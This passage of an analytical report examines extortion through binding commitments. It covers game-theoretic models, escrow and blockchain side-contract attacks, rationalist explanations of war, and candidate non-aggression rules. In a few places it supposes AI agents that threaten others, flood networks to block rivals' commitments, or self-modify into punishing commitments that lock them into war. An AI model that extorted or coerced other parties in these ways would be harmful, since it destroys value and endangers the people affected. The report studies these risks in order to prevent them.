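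With one contract, this gives a Stackelberg equilibrium, named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 modelled a dominant firm that commits first and a rival that adapts. With two contracts, the first can depend on the contents of the second, as in the submarine example. The enlarged tree grows exponentially with the size of the original game, and each further contract adds another exponential increase.

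For two players who can see all earlier moves, there is a shortcut. It works backward through the original tree and lists the outcomes that the first committer can force, called the inducible region:

- At an end point, the list contains just that outcome.
- Where the target moves, the committer can force an outcome on one branch if the list for the other branch contains something worse for the target.
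- Where the committer moves, it can force anything on the list for either branch. If the target can commit too, the committer can also demand that the target bind itself to some other outcome further down, as long as something on the lists is worse for the target.

In the two-by-two game, suppose Row moves first and Column has the first contract. If Row plays top, Column can force (2, 2) or (0, 0), and if Row plays bottom, Column can force (1, 3) or (3, 1). Column can get (1, 3) by threatening Row with (0, 0) if Row plays top. It can get (2, 2) or (3, 1) with similar threats, but not (0, 0), because it has nothing worse to threaten Row with. Column picks (1, 3), in agreement with Harrenstein and colleagues.

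Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if letting players commit, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. The two-by-two game is not resilient because Column gains by committing first. A game is trivially resilient if everyone's favourite outcome is already the equilibrium.

Checking larger games is much harder. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach show that with three players and some hidden moves, even one contract makes the problem NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Their proof turns a logic circuit into a game. The committer's cuts set the inputs to true or false, the other two players' choices reproduce the logic gates, and the committer wins only if the circuit's output is true. A fast way to tell whether the committer can win would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether any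 inputs make the circuit true. More contracts make the problem harder still, and with an unlimited number it is hard even when no moves are hidden. They conjecture that three contracts are enough to make it hard without hidden moves.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld find a similar pattern when players can also commit to payments. A leader facing one follower with known preferences can compute its best commitment quickly. Finding the best commitment becomes NP-hard if several followers respond at once, or if the leader is unsure of its one follower's preferences.

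These results concern the worst cases and give potential victims little protection. An extorter needs only one threat that works, which may be easy to find even when the best one is hard to find. But a designer who wants to certify that a market is safe has to rule out every threat.

### Two escrow designs

Landis and Schwartzbach use this test to compare two escrow designs. The one that fails, by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, is for digital goods. The seller publishes a digital fingerprint of the item. Both sides lock up a deposit, and the buyer also locks up the payment. The seller then submits an item, and the buyer accepts or disputes it. In a dispute, the contract checks the item against the fingerprint, and whichever side was wrong loses its deposit.

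Suppose the item is worth 100 to the buyer, the price is 60 and each deposit is 20. Leaving aside what the item is worth to the seller, the payoffs are:

| Seller sends | Buyer's response | Buyer gets | Seller gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right item | Accepts | 40 | 60 |
| Right item | Disputes | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong item | Accepts | −60 | 60 |
| Wrong item | Disputes | 0 | −20 |

Normally the buyer accepts the right item and disputes a wrong one, so the seller sends the right one. But the seller can first commit to send the wrong item unless the buyer binds itself to dispute a correct delivery. The buyer gets 0 if it refuses and 20 if it complies, even after losing its deposit, so it complies. In this version of the contract, the attack works whenever the deposit is smaller than the buyer's gain from the trade, which is 40 here. In the full version, the seller can also submit garbage, so the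 attack works however large the deposit is.

The seller gets 60 either way, so it would have no reason to attack if it cared only about its own payoff. Landis and Schwartzbach assume that players are "weakly malicious", meaning that when two outcomes give them the same payoff, they choose the one that is worse for others. The attack also depends on the buyer's ability to commit. A buyer that could not bind itself would accept the right item once it arrived, whatever it had said beforehand, so the seller would have no use for the threat.

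In the second design, by Schwartzbach, the seller delivers the item outside the contract. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the seller can give in or contest it. If the seller contests it, both sides put up deposits, and an outside judge, who is right more often than not, decides who gets the money. Because the judge sometimes makes mistakes, a false dispute can cost an honest seller money. The seller therefore strictly prefers an ordinary sale, and Landis and Schwartzbach prove that the equilibrium is the same whichever side commits first.

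That proof covers only the moves in the model. The buyer can't send extra money, for example, so the result doesn't rule out a seller who commits to withhold the item until the buyer pays a bonus.

### Protection from a third party

A commitment by one player can sometimes protect another. Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with a game in which A moves first. If A plays left, C chooses how the game ends, and if A plays right, B chooses. The numbers below rank the outcomes for each player, with 4 as the best:

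| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A left, then C left | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| A left, then C right | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A right, then B left | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| A right, then B right | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Without commitments, A plays right and B plays left, which is the best outcome for B and C and the second best for A. If only one player can commit, it cannot change this outcome. But if A commits first and B second, A can bind itself to play left unless B binds itself to play right. If B refused, C would play right and B would get its worst outcome, so B complies. This gives A its best outcome and C its worst.

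C can prevent this if it commits before A does, by promising to play left if A deploys that contract. B could then refuse and get its second-best outcome, while A would end up worse off than if it had never made the threat, so A leaves B alone. But C can't help if it commits after the other two, because by then it knows whether it will have to keep its promise, and it would rather play right.

Landis and Schwartzbach prove that a game that resists extortion when some number of players can commit also resists it when fewer can. This holds even though one player's commitment can protect another. Resilience requires the game to resist extortion under every order of commitment, including the one in which the extra player goes last, and a last commitment never restores the original outcome. A designer who has shown that a market is safe when everyone can commit therefore doesn't need to check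 whether it stays safe when some participants can't. The converse is false, since the game of A, B and C is safe with one committer and unsafe with two.

### Attacks on blockchain markets

Researchers have since looked for similar attacks in blockchain markets. Space in each block of transactions is limited, so users bid for it with fees paid to the block's producer. In *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) describe a contract that gets one user's transaction included for almost nothing and makes the other users enter a lottery for the remaining space instead of bidding. The attack works if the highest bidders don't value their places much more than the middle bidders do, and it also works against Ethereum's more complicated fee system.

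All the users gain, and the miners lose their fees. The threat against users who refuse is mostly a return to ordinary bidding, so the scheme is closer to a buyers' cartel than to extortion. But a rule that covered only harm to the threatened parties would leave out the miners' loss.

In *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2024) consider currency exchanges and compare the producers of successive blocks to ice-lolly vendors along a one-way boardwalk. A lolly is worth 1 to the customer at the first vendor, but loses a fixed proportion of its value with each vendor the customer walks past. If it is worth 0.9 at the second vendor, ordinary competition limits the first vendor's price to 0.1, because the customer could walk on and get a lolly for nothing.

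Now suppose the first vendor commits before everyone else to giving its lollies away if any rival commits to a price below 1. If all the rivals charge 1, it demands that the customer commit to paying it 1. The rivals can't gain by undercutting a vendor that would respond by charging nothing, so they may as well comply, and a small bribe would give them a reason to. The customer's gain falls from 0.9 to zero. Landis and Schwartzbach did not think blockchains could support this attack when they wrote, but warned that more capable blockchains might.

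A contract can also give a weak group bargaining power. Hajjar (2024), in *Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance*, considers people who lend money to a decentralized exchange and earn a share of its trading fees. The exchange's governing body can take a cut of those earnings. Individual lenders can't do much about this, because traders prefer the exchange with the most money in it.

In Hajjar's scheme, the lenders put their money into the exchange through a shared contract. If the cut rises above a set limit, and the contract holds more than half of the exchange's funds, the contract creates a copy of the exchange without the cut, moves the lenders' money there and locks it in for a while. A governing body that cares about its long-term income will keep the cut at the limit, though a short-sighted one might take what it can and let the lenders leave. The threat is contrived in Elhauge's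 sense if the lenders would otherwise stay. But they only threaten to withdraw their own money, much as strikers withhold their labour, and many people would call that hard bargaining.

### Unknown payoffs and disputed order

Most of these models assume that the players know each other's payoffs, can read each other's commitments and commit in a fixed order. Harrenstein and colleagues do not specify what determines the order. In their 2023 paper on blockchains, Landis and Schwartzbach assume that the network sets it at random. But the order determines whether Row keeps its payoff of 2 or gets only 1, so players have good reason to compete over it.

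In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) expect AI agents to do this. An agent might, for example, flood the network so that other agents' commitments don't get through. The operators of a commitment device may also be players. Block producers can already read pending transactions and insert their own just before or after them.

Agents also differ in their ability to commit. *From PBS to ePBS* (2026) analyses the auctions in which Ethereum's validators sell the right to assemble a block. Large institutions can make their promises believable through reputation and repeated dealings, but a validator who works alone and anonymously cannot. The paper examines secure hardware that would let such a validator bind itself to an announced policy. This hardware would help the validator keep promises in an auction, but it could also support a threat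 in a game like the one between Row and Column.

In Gudmundsson and Hougaard's model, players submit binding reaction functions simultaneously rather than committing in order. They prove that in two-player games, an outcome can be an equilibrium exactly when each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself by choosing a fixed action. Row can guarantee itself 1 by playing bottom, and Column can guarantee itself 2 by playing left. Both (2, 2) and (1, 3) therefore qualify, and the theory doesn't predict which will occur. With four or more players, any outcome can be an equilibrium, although this result relies on highly artificial commitments.

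To narrow the possibilities, Gudmundsson and Hougaard consider "safe" reaction functions, which never leave a player with less than it could have guaranteed itself. This rules out Column's threat, because carrying it out would leave Column with 0 instead of 2. The only remaining outcome is (2, 2). However, safety doesn't restrict the harm a player may do to others. If Column got 2 instead of 0 in the top right, it could carry out the threat without losing anything. The threat would then count as safe, and Row would still have to choose between 0 and 1.

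Full information is also a demanding assumption. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that conditional commitments often require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. Sun and colleagues add that agents may refuse to reveal these to protect privacy or commercial secrets, and may rely on intermediaries instead. They note that these intermediaries could take bribes to misreport what an agent has committed to.

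An extorter may also misjudge its target. Suppose Column believes that the bottom left outcome is worth 1 to Row, when it is worth −1. Column makes the same commitment as before, expecting Row to give in. Row plays top, because 0 is better than −1. Column must then play right, as it committed to do, and both players get 0 when they could have had 2.

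## When and why extortion lowers expected value

Column wanted its threat to transfer value from Row to itself, but it misjudged Row, and the threat destroyed value instead. Extortion can transfer value or destroy it, and the total loss depends largely on how often targets refuse.

### Transfer and destruction

The essay *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, but pressing it would cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

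If Bob pays, Alice has $11,000 and Bob has $9,000, so the total is still $20,000. If he refuses and she presses the button, Alice has $9,500, Bob has nothing, and $10,500 has disappeared.

Suppose Alice has bound herself to press the button whenever Bob refuses, and let q be the probability that he refuses. Her expected gain is 1,000(1 − q) − 500q, which is positive as long as q is below two thirds. Bob's expected loss is 1,000(1 − q) + 10,000q. Their joint expected loss is Bob's loss minus Alice's gain, or 10,500q.

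| How often Bob refuses | Alice's expected gain | Bob's expected loss | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 10% | $850 | $1,900 | $1,050 |
| One third | $500 | $4,000 | $3,500 |
| 60% | $100 | $6,400 | $6,300 |
| Two thirds | $0 | $7,000 | $7,000 |

Alice has no reason to count Bob's losses when she decides whether to threaten him. At a refusal rate of 60%, she would still threaten him for an expected gain of $100, although it would cost Bob $6,400.

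According to the essay's rules of thumb, extortion works well only if the threatener can gain more than it risks, the target would lose much more by refusing than by paying, and the threat hurts the target more than the threatener. Alice's threat meets all three conditions. If pressing the button cost her all her money, though, the threat would not be credible by the essay's standards. A program that pressed the button automatically would make the threat credible even then, and Alice would profit on average from deploying it if Bob refused less than one time in eleven.

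If Bob knows that Alice's program will press the button, paying saves him $9,000. Harrenstein and colleagues proved that an extorter who knows everyone's payoffs need not waste anything. So we need to explain why a sensible target would ever refuse.

### Private information and bluffing

Political scientists have a similar puzzle about war. Wars destroy things, so both sides would do better to agree in advance on the outcome the fighting would have produced. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each side on average, and both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, both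 prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B.

This range can vanish if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each is certain of victory, each expects $80 from war, and no split of the $100 gives both that much. Fearon argues that rational parties with the same information would not disagree like this, so each must know something the other doesn't. They could avoid war by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to misrepresent it. A state that would rather give way than fight can get better terms by looking eager to fight.

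Alice could have the same trouble with her targets. Suppose she can choose how much to demand. She knows that her button would destroy $10,000 for 80% of people in Bob's position, but only $2,000 for the other 20%, who have hidden the rest of their money. Each will pay up to the amount they would lose. If Alice could tell them apart, she would demand slightly less than that amount from each, and they would all pay. Since she can't, she can either demand just under $2,000 and get it from everyone, or demand just under $10,000 and gain about $7,900 on average. She makes the larger demand, so the 20% who hid money refuse and lose $2,000 each.

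Alice can't solve this by asking, because everyone would claim to have only $2,000. Fearon proves something similar about states. If states can say anything without consequence, a challenger that doesn't choose its demands at random will demand the same amount whatever the other side announces, and the risk of war stays the same. States can back up their words with steps that a bluffer would be less willing to take, such as mobilizing troops, but these steps can make war more likely. Disclosing information can also hurt a state's chances of winning. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even. The Japanese had better intelligence, but explaining how they planned to win would have made them less likely to succeed.

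Targets also face uncertainty, because some threats are bluffs. Bob should pay $1,000 to protect $10,000 only if there is at least a 10% chance that the threat is real. If he can't tell real threats from bluffs and more than nine in ten are bluffs, he will ignore them all and occasionally lose the $10,000. A readable commitment lets him check whether Alice has bound herself to carry out her threat. Fewer threats should then fail because targets don't believe them, but threatening also becomes more profitable, so there may well be more threats. Alice still won't know how much Bob is willing to pay.

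Conflict can occur even when everyone knows everyone else's preferences. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) models a player who claims part of a shared resource and a responder who sees only a noisy signal of how much was claimed before deciding whether to accept or fight. If the responder always accepted, the claimant would take so much that the responder would have been better off fighting. The responder must therefore fight whenever the signal looks bad enough, which sometimes happens by chance. The risk of conflict falls as the signal becomes clearer. Published code that states a demand exactly would help, but it is harder to tell how much an agent is taking if it slowly encroaches on shared storage or bandwidth.

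Some conflicts instead happen because the parties cannot bind themselves. Fearon describes two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. Similarly, a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later, so a rival may attack while its own chances of winning are still good.

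Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that commitment problems explain long wars better than private information does. After a few years of fighting, the two sides usually know each other's strength and resolve fairly well, yet 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. Powell also sees disputes over things that cannot be divided, which Fearon treats as a separate possible cause of war, as commitment problems. Both sides would prefer a lottery to a war, but the loser might not respect the result. A mechanism that refused all commitments to stop extortion would give up a remedy for these conflicts.

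### Commitment races

The ability to commit creates a risk that two parties will bind themselves to incompatible demands. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that some agents will rush to commit. He describes agents that judge their options only by expected consequences, regardless of how the situation came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and will give in to credible threats unless they have a strong enough reason to protect their reputation. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

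The outcome depends on what each agent knows about the others when it commits, not on who commits first in time. If Bob hasn't yet learned about Alice's program when he commits never to pay, the program can't influence his choice, but if he learns about it first, he pays. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has learned or thought very much, although they would all do better if everyone waited. Two agents that commit without knowing about each other can both end up unable to back down, like drivers in a game of chicken who have both thrown out their steering wheels.

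Agents can end up in this position even if they only want to defend themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and are locked into all-out war.

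The two standards can conflict. For example, two agents are dividing $100 and get nothing if they fail to agree, and agent A has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two agents' gains, which gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, which is $50 for A and $100 for B, so A gets about $33 and B gets about $67. If A insists on the Nash solution and B insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, their demands total $117, and each thinks the other is bullying it. If they swapped standards, their demands would total only $83 and would be compatible.

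A commitment to punish aggression is dangerous if the parties define aggression differently. This is a reason to put one definition into a shared mechanism instead of letting each agent write its own.

Devastating threats are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo argues that an AI system might be able to make a lifelong commitment by changing its code, and that others might find that commitment easier to believe. Some AI systems might also be hard to retaliate against, or might not expect to meet anyone who would exploit a reputation for weakness. Kokotajlo adds that even intelligent systems might fail to see and avoid the danger, because the race pushes them to commit early, when they may not yet be wise enough.

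The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that commitment races happen only among agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. If someone demanded $6 out of $10 in the ultimatum game, Yudkowsky would refuse often enough that the demand earned no more on average than a fair demand for $5. Nobody could then gain by committing to an unfair demand first.

A threatener gains nothing by committing first against a target that won't give in, but it needs to know this before it commits. If it expected to meet only targets that give in, it may already have committed, and it will carry out its threat even though it gains nothing. An exploiter can also adopt the same reasoning as the target and refuse to be influenced by anyone else's firmness. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he was describing properties a solution should have and could not derive a solution from first principles.

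Kokotajlo agreed that agents worth calling rational would probably handle these situations well. He was less sure that people would build such agents, since under standard game theory a player should make the best response to whatever others have committed to. He later wrote that he expected AI systems to manage at least as well as people do, but he still treated the problem as a priority. The disagreement is mostly about which agents will exist. Racing to commit first helps an agent if most others give way to whoever does so, but it mainly leads to pointless fights if few do.

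### Weapons, defences and lost trade

Extortion can waste resources even if nobody ever refuses. *The Cost of Transfers* (Tullock, 1971) pointed out that people spend resources on obtaining transfers and on preventing them, including in theft and war. Economists had previously treated transfers as no loss to society, because one person gains what another loses. *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (Posner, 1974) separates the resources spent this way from the property destroyed, using the example of a thief who takes three radios from a house and drops one on the way out. Society loses the broken radio and the effort that goes into stealing and guarding radios, but not the other two radios, which have changed hands.

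This spending can use up most of what the winner gains. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, describes a firm that can earn a monopoly profit of $100 by spending $99 to force out its competitors. The firm ends up only $1 better off, so the monopoly looks almost harmless in its accounts. Posner's model assumes that firms compete for monopolies until the expected profit is zero. If would-be extorters competed like this for Alice's button, and targets refused 10% of the time, they would spend a total of $850 to obtain it. The joint loss would rise from $1,050 to $1,900, and the extorters would gain nothing on average.

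Bob would spend money as well. *Individual precautions to prevent theft* (1991) models a potential victim who tries to minimize expected theft losses plus the cost of precautions. If Bob is sure he will face Alice's threat and would refuse 10% of the time, complete protection is worth up to $1,900 to him. If he buys it for $1,500, nobody extorts him, but he is $1,500 poorer than if such threats did not exist.

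Arms can also lead to fighting. Powell notes that a state may choose war if deterring an attack would use more resources in the long run than it expects to lose by trying to eliminate the threat. For AI agents, much depends on whether attack or defence takes fewer resources. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that if AI improves cyberattacks more than defences, extortion could take fewer resources, become more widespread and perhaps be harder to detect.

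Some precautions against extortion require giving up useful things. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* observes that Alice could not extort Bob if he had a PhD instead of money, even if her button could erase the PhD, because he would have nothing she wanted. But Bob could not easily trade his PhD for anything either. He could also hide what he values so that Alice doesn't know which threat would hurt him most, but a potential trading partner would then have trouble working out what to offer him.

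Suppose a deal would earn Bob $300 but require him to keep his money for a day in an account that Alice's button can reach. If there is a one in five chance that she will threaten him, and a threat costs him $1,900 on average, his expected loss is $380. This is more than the deal would earn him, so he turns it down, and both he and his trading partner miss out. Agents that must reveal their code to cooperate face a similar choice if the code also reveals their weaknesses. Nobody makes a threat in these cases, so counting threats carried out would miss the loss.

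### Agents who do not know their role

An agent that might be either Alice or Bob has a selfish reason to want extortion banned. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that agents on average have an interest in making threats less feasible, as long as they are unsure enough whether they will be making threats or receiving them. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Extortion lowers the combined expected payoff of the threatener and the target.
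2. Each agent thinks it is equally likely to be in either role, with the same stakes.
3. Each agent wants to maximize its own expected payoff.
4. A ban would work, would cost less than the extortion it prevented, and would not block anything more valuable.

If all four are true, every agent should prefer the ban. With a 10% refusal rate, an agent that is equally likely to be Alice or Bob has an even chance of gaining $850 or losing $1,900, so it loses $525 on average. The agent doesn't have to care about other agents or compare its welfare with theirs, because it is weighing only its own possible gains and losses. Risk aversion strengthens the case for the ban, since the worst outcome is to be Bob and lose everything.

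Agents that all want a ban on extortion may still fail to create one. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares measures against extortion to a public good, which everyone would prefer that others provide. It also leaves open whether such measures would benefit the average agent on balance. Adding a rule against extortion to a mechanism that agents already use for contracts might make a ban easier to create, but somebody would still have to design and enforce the rule.

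#### Agents who know they are strong

The second premise fails for an agent that expects to hold the button. If it has probability p of being Alice, its expected payoff from allowing extortion is 850p − 1,900(1 − p), which is positive when p is above about 69%. An AI agent with far more computing power than anyone it deals with might well be that confident of being Alice.

Since the extortion wastes $1,050 on average, Bob could pay Alice to accept a ban. A payment of $1,000 would leave Alice $150 better off than making the threat, and Bob $900 better off than facing it. But Alice was going to demand the same $1,000, and paying it would give other agents a reason to acquire buttons in order to be paid to give them up. It would be better to agree on the ban before anyone knows who will be strong.

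A strong agent might still accept a ban under some theories of decision-making. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that an agent might follow whatever policy would have been best before it learned its position. It might also believe that similar agents will make similar choices. This second idea could matter for AI systems because many agents may run on the same model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that such agents might avoid aggression because they expect their copies to behave as they do. This would do little to protect a target that is very different from the threatener. An agent that maximizes its payoff given what it knows would also still use its advantage.

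#### Threats that never fail

If Bob always pays, Alice gains $1,000 and Bob loses $1,000. An agent equally likely to be either of them expects to break even, so it has no reason to want a ban unless it is risk-averse. The first premise is true again if Alice had to spend money to get the button, if Bob spent money trying to protect himself, or if what changes hands is worth less to the taker than to the victim. Posner mentions this last effect as another possible loss from theft.

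Sometimes the extorter values what it takes more than the victim does. A desperately poor agent might extort a small sum from a rich one that would hardly miss it. If the threat is certain to work and uses almost no resources, the extortion may increase total welfare. Any objection to it then has to rest on the rich agent's right to its money, which depends on the disputed question of what people owe one another.

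#### Threats that deter greater harm

The fourth premise fails if a ban also stops threats that prevent worse things. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* points out that during the Cold War, neither superpower had much reason to demand money by threatening a nuclear attack, because the other could have responded in kind.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives Bob a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out the threat costs Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000. Alice now expects to gain from a threat only if Bob refuses less than about 29% of the time. If he refuses a third of the time, his button deters her and prevents an expected joint loss of $3,500. But if he refuses only 10% of the time, she still threatens him, and his button raises the expected joint loss from $1,050 to $1,350.

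Deterrence can also fail by accident. In a repeated version of Wolitzky's model, the responder can hold the claimant to a smaller share by fighting whenever the signal exceeds a set threshold, as long as both sides can see the signal. Noise will sometimes push the signal above the threshold, and the responder must then fight or lose its power to deter. In a variant where fighting never stops once it has started, the two sides are almost certain to fight eventually. A public record of what each agent has claimed would make deterrence easier and safer.

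Some threats benefit people even though they look like extortion when compared with what a selfish person would do unprompted. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency. Suppose a rescue costs the rescuer $100 and saves the victim $10,000. If the threat of punishment always secures the rescue, an agent that is equally likely to be the rescuer or the victim gains $4,950 on average. An agent that does not know its role should therefore want to ban Alice's threat but allow the threat of punishment.

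The ban's effect also depends on which commitments it covers. If Alice can wire up her button outside the commitment mechanism, a rule that forbids every threat inside it would take away Bob's means of deterring her while leaving her free to extort him.

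## What a minimal non-aggression rule would say

A minimal non-aggression rule would block extortion and forbid as little else as possible. It should stop agent 1's program in the coin game and Column's threat in the two-by-two game. It should still allow the promise to copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, let a responder refuse an unfair split, and let a victim retaliate.

### Four candidate rules

The rules are easiest to state if a conditional commitment is written as a function, as Harrenstein and colleagues do. The committer is the agent that binds itself, and the target is the other party. The target takes an action a, and the commitment c fixes the committer's response, c(a). Without a commitment, the committer's best response to a would be b(a). The target's payoff when it does a and the committer responds with x is T(a, x). In the coin game, b(keep) is to do nothing and c(keep) is annihilation.

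The four formulations below are this report's own, although the second borrows its baseline from the philosopher David Gauthier.

- **Rule 1 (response baseline).** For every action a, T(a, c(a)) must be at least T(a, b(a)). Whatever the target does, the commitment leaves it no worse off than the committer's uncommitted best response would.
- **Rule 2 (absence baseline).** For every action a, T(a, c(a)) must be at least N(a), which is what the target would get from the same action if the committer were not there.
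- **Rule 3 (breach exception).** Rule 1 or Rule 2 applies, but if the target pushes someone else below their baseline, the committer may harm it in return, up to the point where the target has lost what it gained from the breach.
- **Rule 4 (consent).** A commitment binds only if everyone it affects agrees to it.

| Commitment | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annihilate unless given the coin | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
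| Play right if Row plays top | Blocked | Depends on what Row would have without Column | No change | Blocked |
| Copy the first mover | Allowed | Depends on what defecting does | Allowed in part where Rule 2 blocks it | Allowed |
| Refuse a 9:1 split | Blocked | Allowed, unless the money was the proposer's | No change, unless a 9:1 offer is a breach | Blocked |
| Retaliate after an attack | Blocked, if retaliation gains nothing | Blocked | Allowed up to the limit | Blocked |

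### The response baseline

Rule 1 blocks agent 1's program because an uncommitted agent 1 would do nothing if agent 2 kept the coin. Landis and Schwartzbach note that agent 1 can force any outcome except annihilation if it can commit. Under Rule 1, it can't change the outcome.

In the two-by-two game, Column has four possible commitments:

| Reply to top | Reply to bottom | Row then plays | Payoffs (Row, Column) | Rule 1 |
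|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Top | 2, 2 | Allowed |
| Left | Right | Bottom | 3, 1 | Allowed |
| Right | Left | Bottom | 1, 3 | Blocked |
| Right | Right | Bottom | 3, 1 | Blocked |

Rule 1 blocks the third, which is the threat, because Row would get 0 from playing top, whereas an uncommitted Column would have played left and given Row 2. It also blocks the fourth, even though Row would end up with 3, because Row would again get 0 if it played top, and the rule covers every action Row might take, including those it has no reason to take.

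A looser rule that compared only the final outcomes would allow some threats. Suppose a house is worth $100,000 to its owner, and a buyer binds itself to pay $101,000 if he sells and to burn the house down if he doesn't. The owner sells and is $1,000 better off, so the looser rule allows this. But if the house is really worth $120,000 to him, he still sells, and he loses $19,000. Rule 1 blocks the commitment without anyone needing to know the house's value to him, because any owner who doesn't sell would rather his house didn't burn.

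The promise to copy passes Rule 1. A first mover that cooperates gets 3 instead of the 0 it would get with an uncommitted second mover, and a first mover that defects gets 1 either way.

Under any commitment Rule 1 allows, the target can still do what it would have done without the commitment and get at least as much as before, so a target that understands the commitment can't lose by it. A self-interested committer won't bind itself unless it expects to gain. Every commitment made under Rule 1 is therefore a Pareto improvement if there are only two parties, the target moves first, and both know the payoffs.

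The weakness of Rule 1 is that it treats the target as entitled to the uncommitted outcome. In the ultimatum game, a responder that cares only about money would accept $1 rather than nothing, so the proposer is entitled to its $9, and the responder may not commit to refusing. Yet according to the encyclopedia entry *Artificial Morality*, experiments show that most people will carry out irrational threats to punish unfair actions. A responder that preferred nothing to an insulting offer could commit to refusing under Rule 1, because refusal would be its best response. Since the rule denies this option to purely self-interested agents, it gives an owner a reason to train an agent to be resentful.

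### Gauthier's proviso

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued that morality consists of the constraints that self-interested people would accept in a bargain. The terms of a bargain depend on where the parties start, and Gauthier didn't want them to start from what they could seize or get by threats. He rejected James Buchanan's proposal to start from what people would get if they all simply pursued their own interests. He also rejected John Harsanyi's proposal to start from the outcome of each side's threats.

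Gauthier's starting point instead has to satisfy a "Lockean proviso", named after John Locke's condition that people who take land for themselves leave enough, and as good, for others. The proviso prohibits "bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another", in the wording that Lehning treats as central in *Right constraints?* (1990). I worsen your situation if you would have been better off in my absence. Gauthier thought this was the weakest constraint that would make interaction mutually beneficial, and the strongest that would leave people free to pursue their own interests, so he was also looking for a minimal rule.

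One of Gauthier's reasons for excluding coercion, in a passage that *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009) quotes, is that if you seize the products of my labour and then propose a deal, I may have to accept it, but I won't comply voluntarily. For example, suppose A forces B to work, which leaves A with 5 and B with 1 after A has paid for guards. If B worked freely, they would have 12 between them. Splitting the gain of 6 equally gives A 8 and B 4. If they had started from the 3 that each could make alone, they would get 6 each. On Gauthier's view, B might accept the first deal but wouldn't keep it, because once A has sent the guards away, B would be giving up 2 to avoid a danger that no longer exists.

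This argument is much weaker for agents that can bind themselves. B could lock its side of the deal into a smart contract and would then have to comply, however much it resented the terms. Gauthier also argued that a threatener would not carry out a threat if doing so would hurt the threatener. That argument fails too, because the threatener could bind itself to carry out the threat.

Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, considers a better argument on Gauthier's behalf. Two agents each decide whether to invest in preying on the other before they bargain. They get 3 each if neither invests and 2 each if both do. If the bargain starts from what each could take by force, a lone predator gets 4 and its victim gets 1, so both invest and get 2 each. If the bargain ignores force, predation wastes resources without improving anyone's position, so neither invests.

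Koons then shows that this doesn't justify Gauthier's baseline. The parties could start from a hypothetical fight in which each has only its native strength, without the weapons or defences it has acquired. Nobody would gain by arming, but the naturally strong would still get more. So the waste from arming is a reason to ignore acquired power, but not native strength. This distinction may matter less for AI agents than for people, because somebody built or bought almost all of an AI agent's abilities, and it's hard to say what its native strength would be.

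Gauthier conceded that his argument assumes people are equally rational, and that differences in technology undermine this assumption. The proviso also applies only among people who expect to benefit from cooperating, so it gives a strong agent no reason to spare one that has nothing to offer.

### The absence baseline

Rule 2 uses Gauthier's baseline but drops his condition that the committer must benefit. With that condition, the rule would cover agent 1 taking the coin, but not agent 1 destroying everything after a refusal, since that benefits nobody.

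Rule 2 allows a responder to commit to refusing a 9:1 split of $10 if the money is available only when both players agree. The proposer would have nothing without the responder, so a refusal leaves it no worse off. If the $10 already belongs to the proposer and the responder can destroy it by refusing, Rule 2 blocks the same commitment. The payoff table is the same in both cases, so a machine that had only the table could not apply the rule.

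The two-by-two game has the same problem. Suppose top means making a part that only Column would buy, and right means not buying it. Without Column, Row would get nothing for the part, so Rule 2 allows the threat not to buy as ordinary hard bargaining. But if top means farming a field and right means flooding it, Rule 2 blocks the threat to flood.

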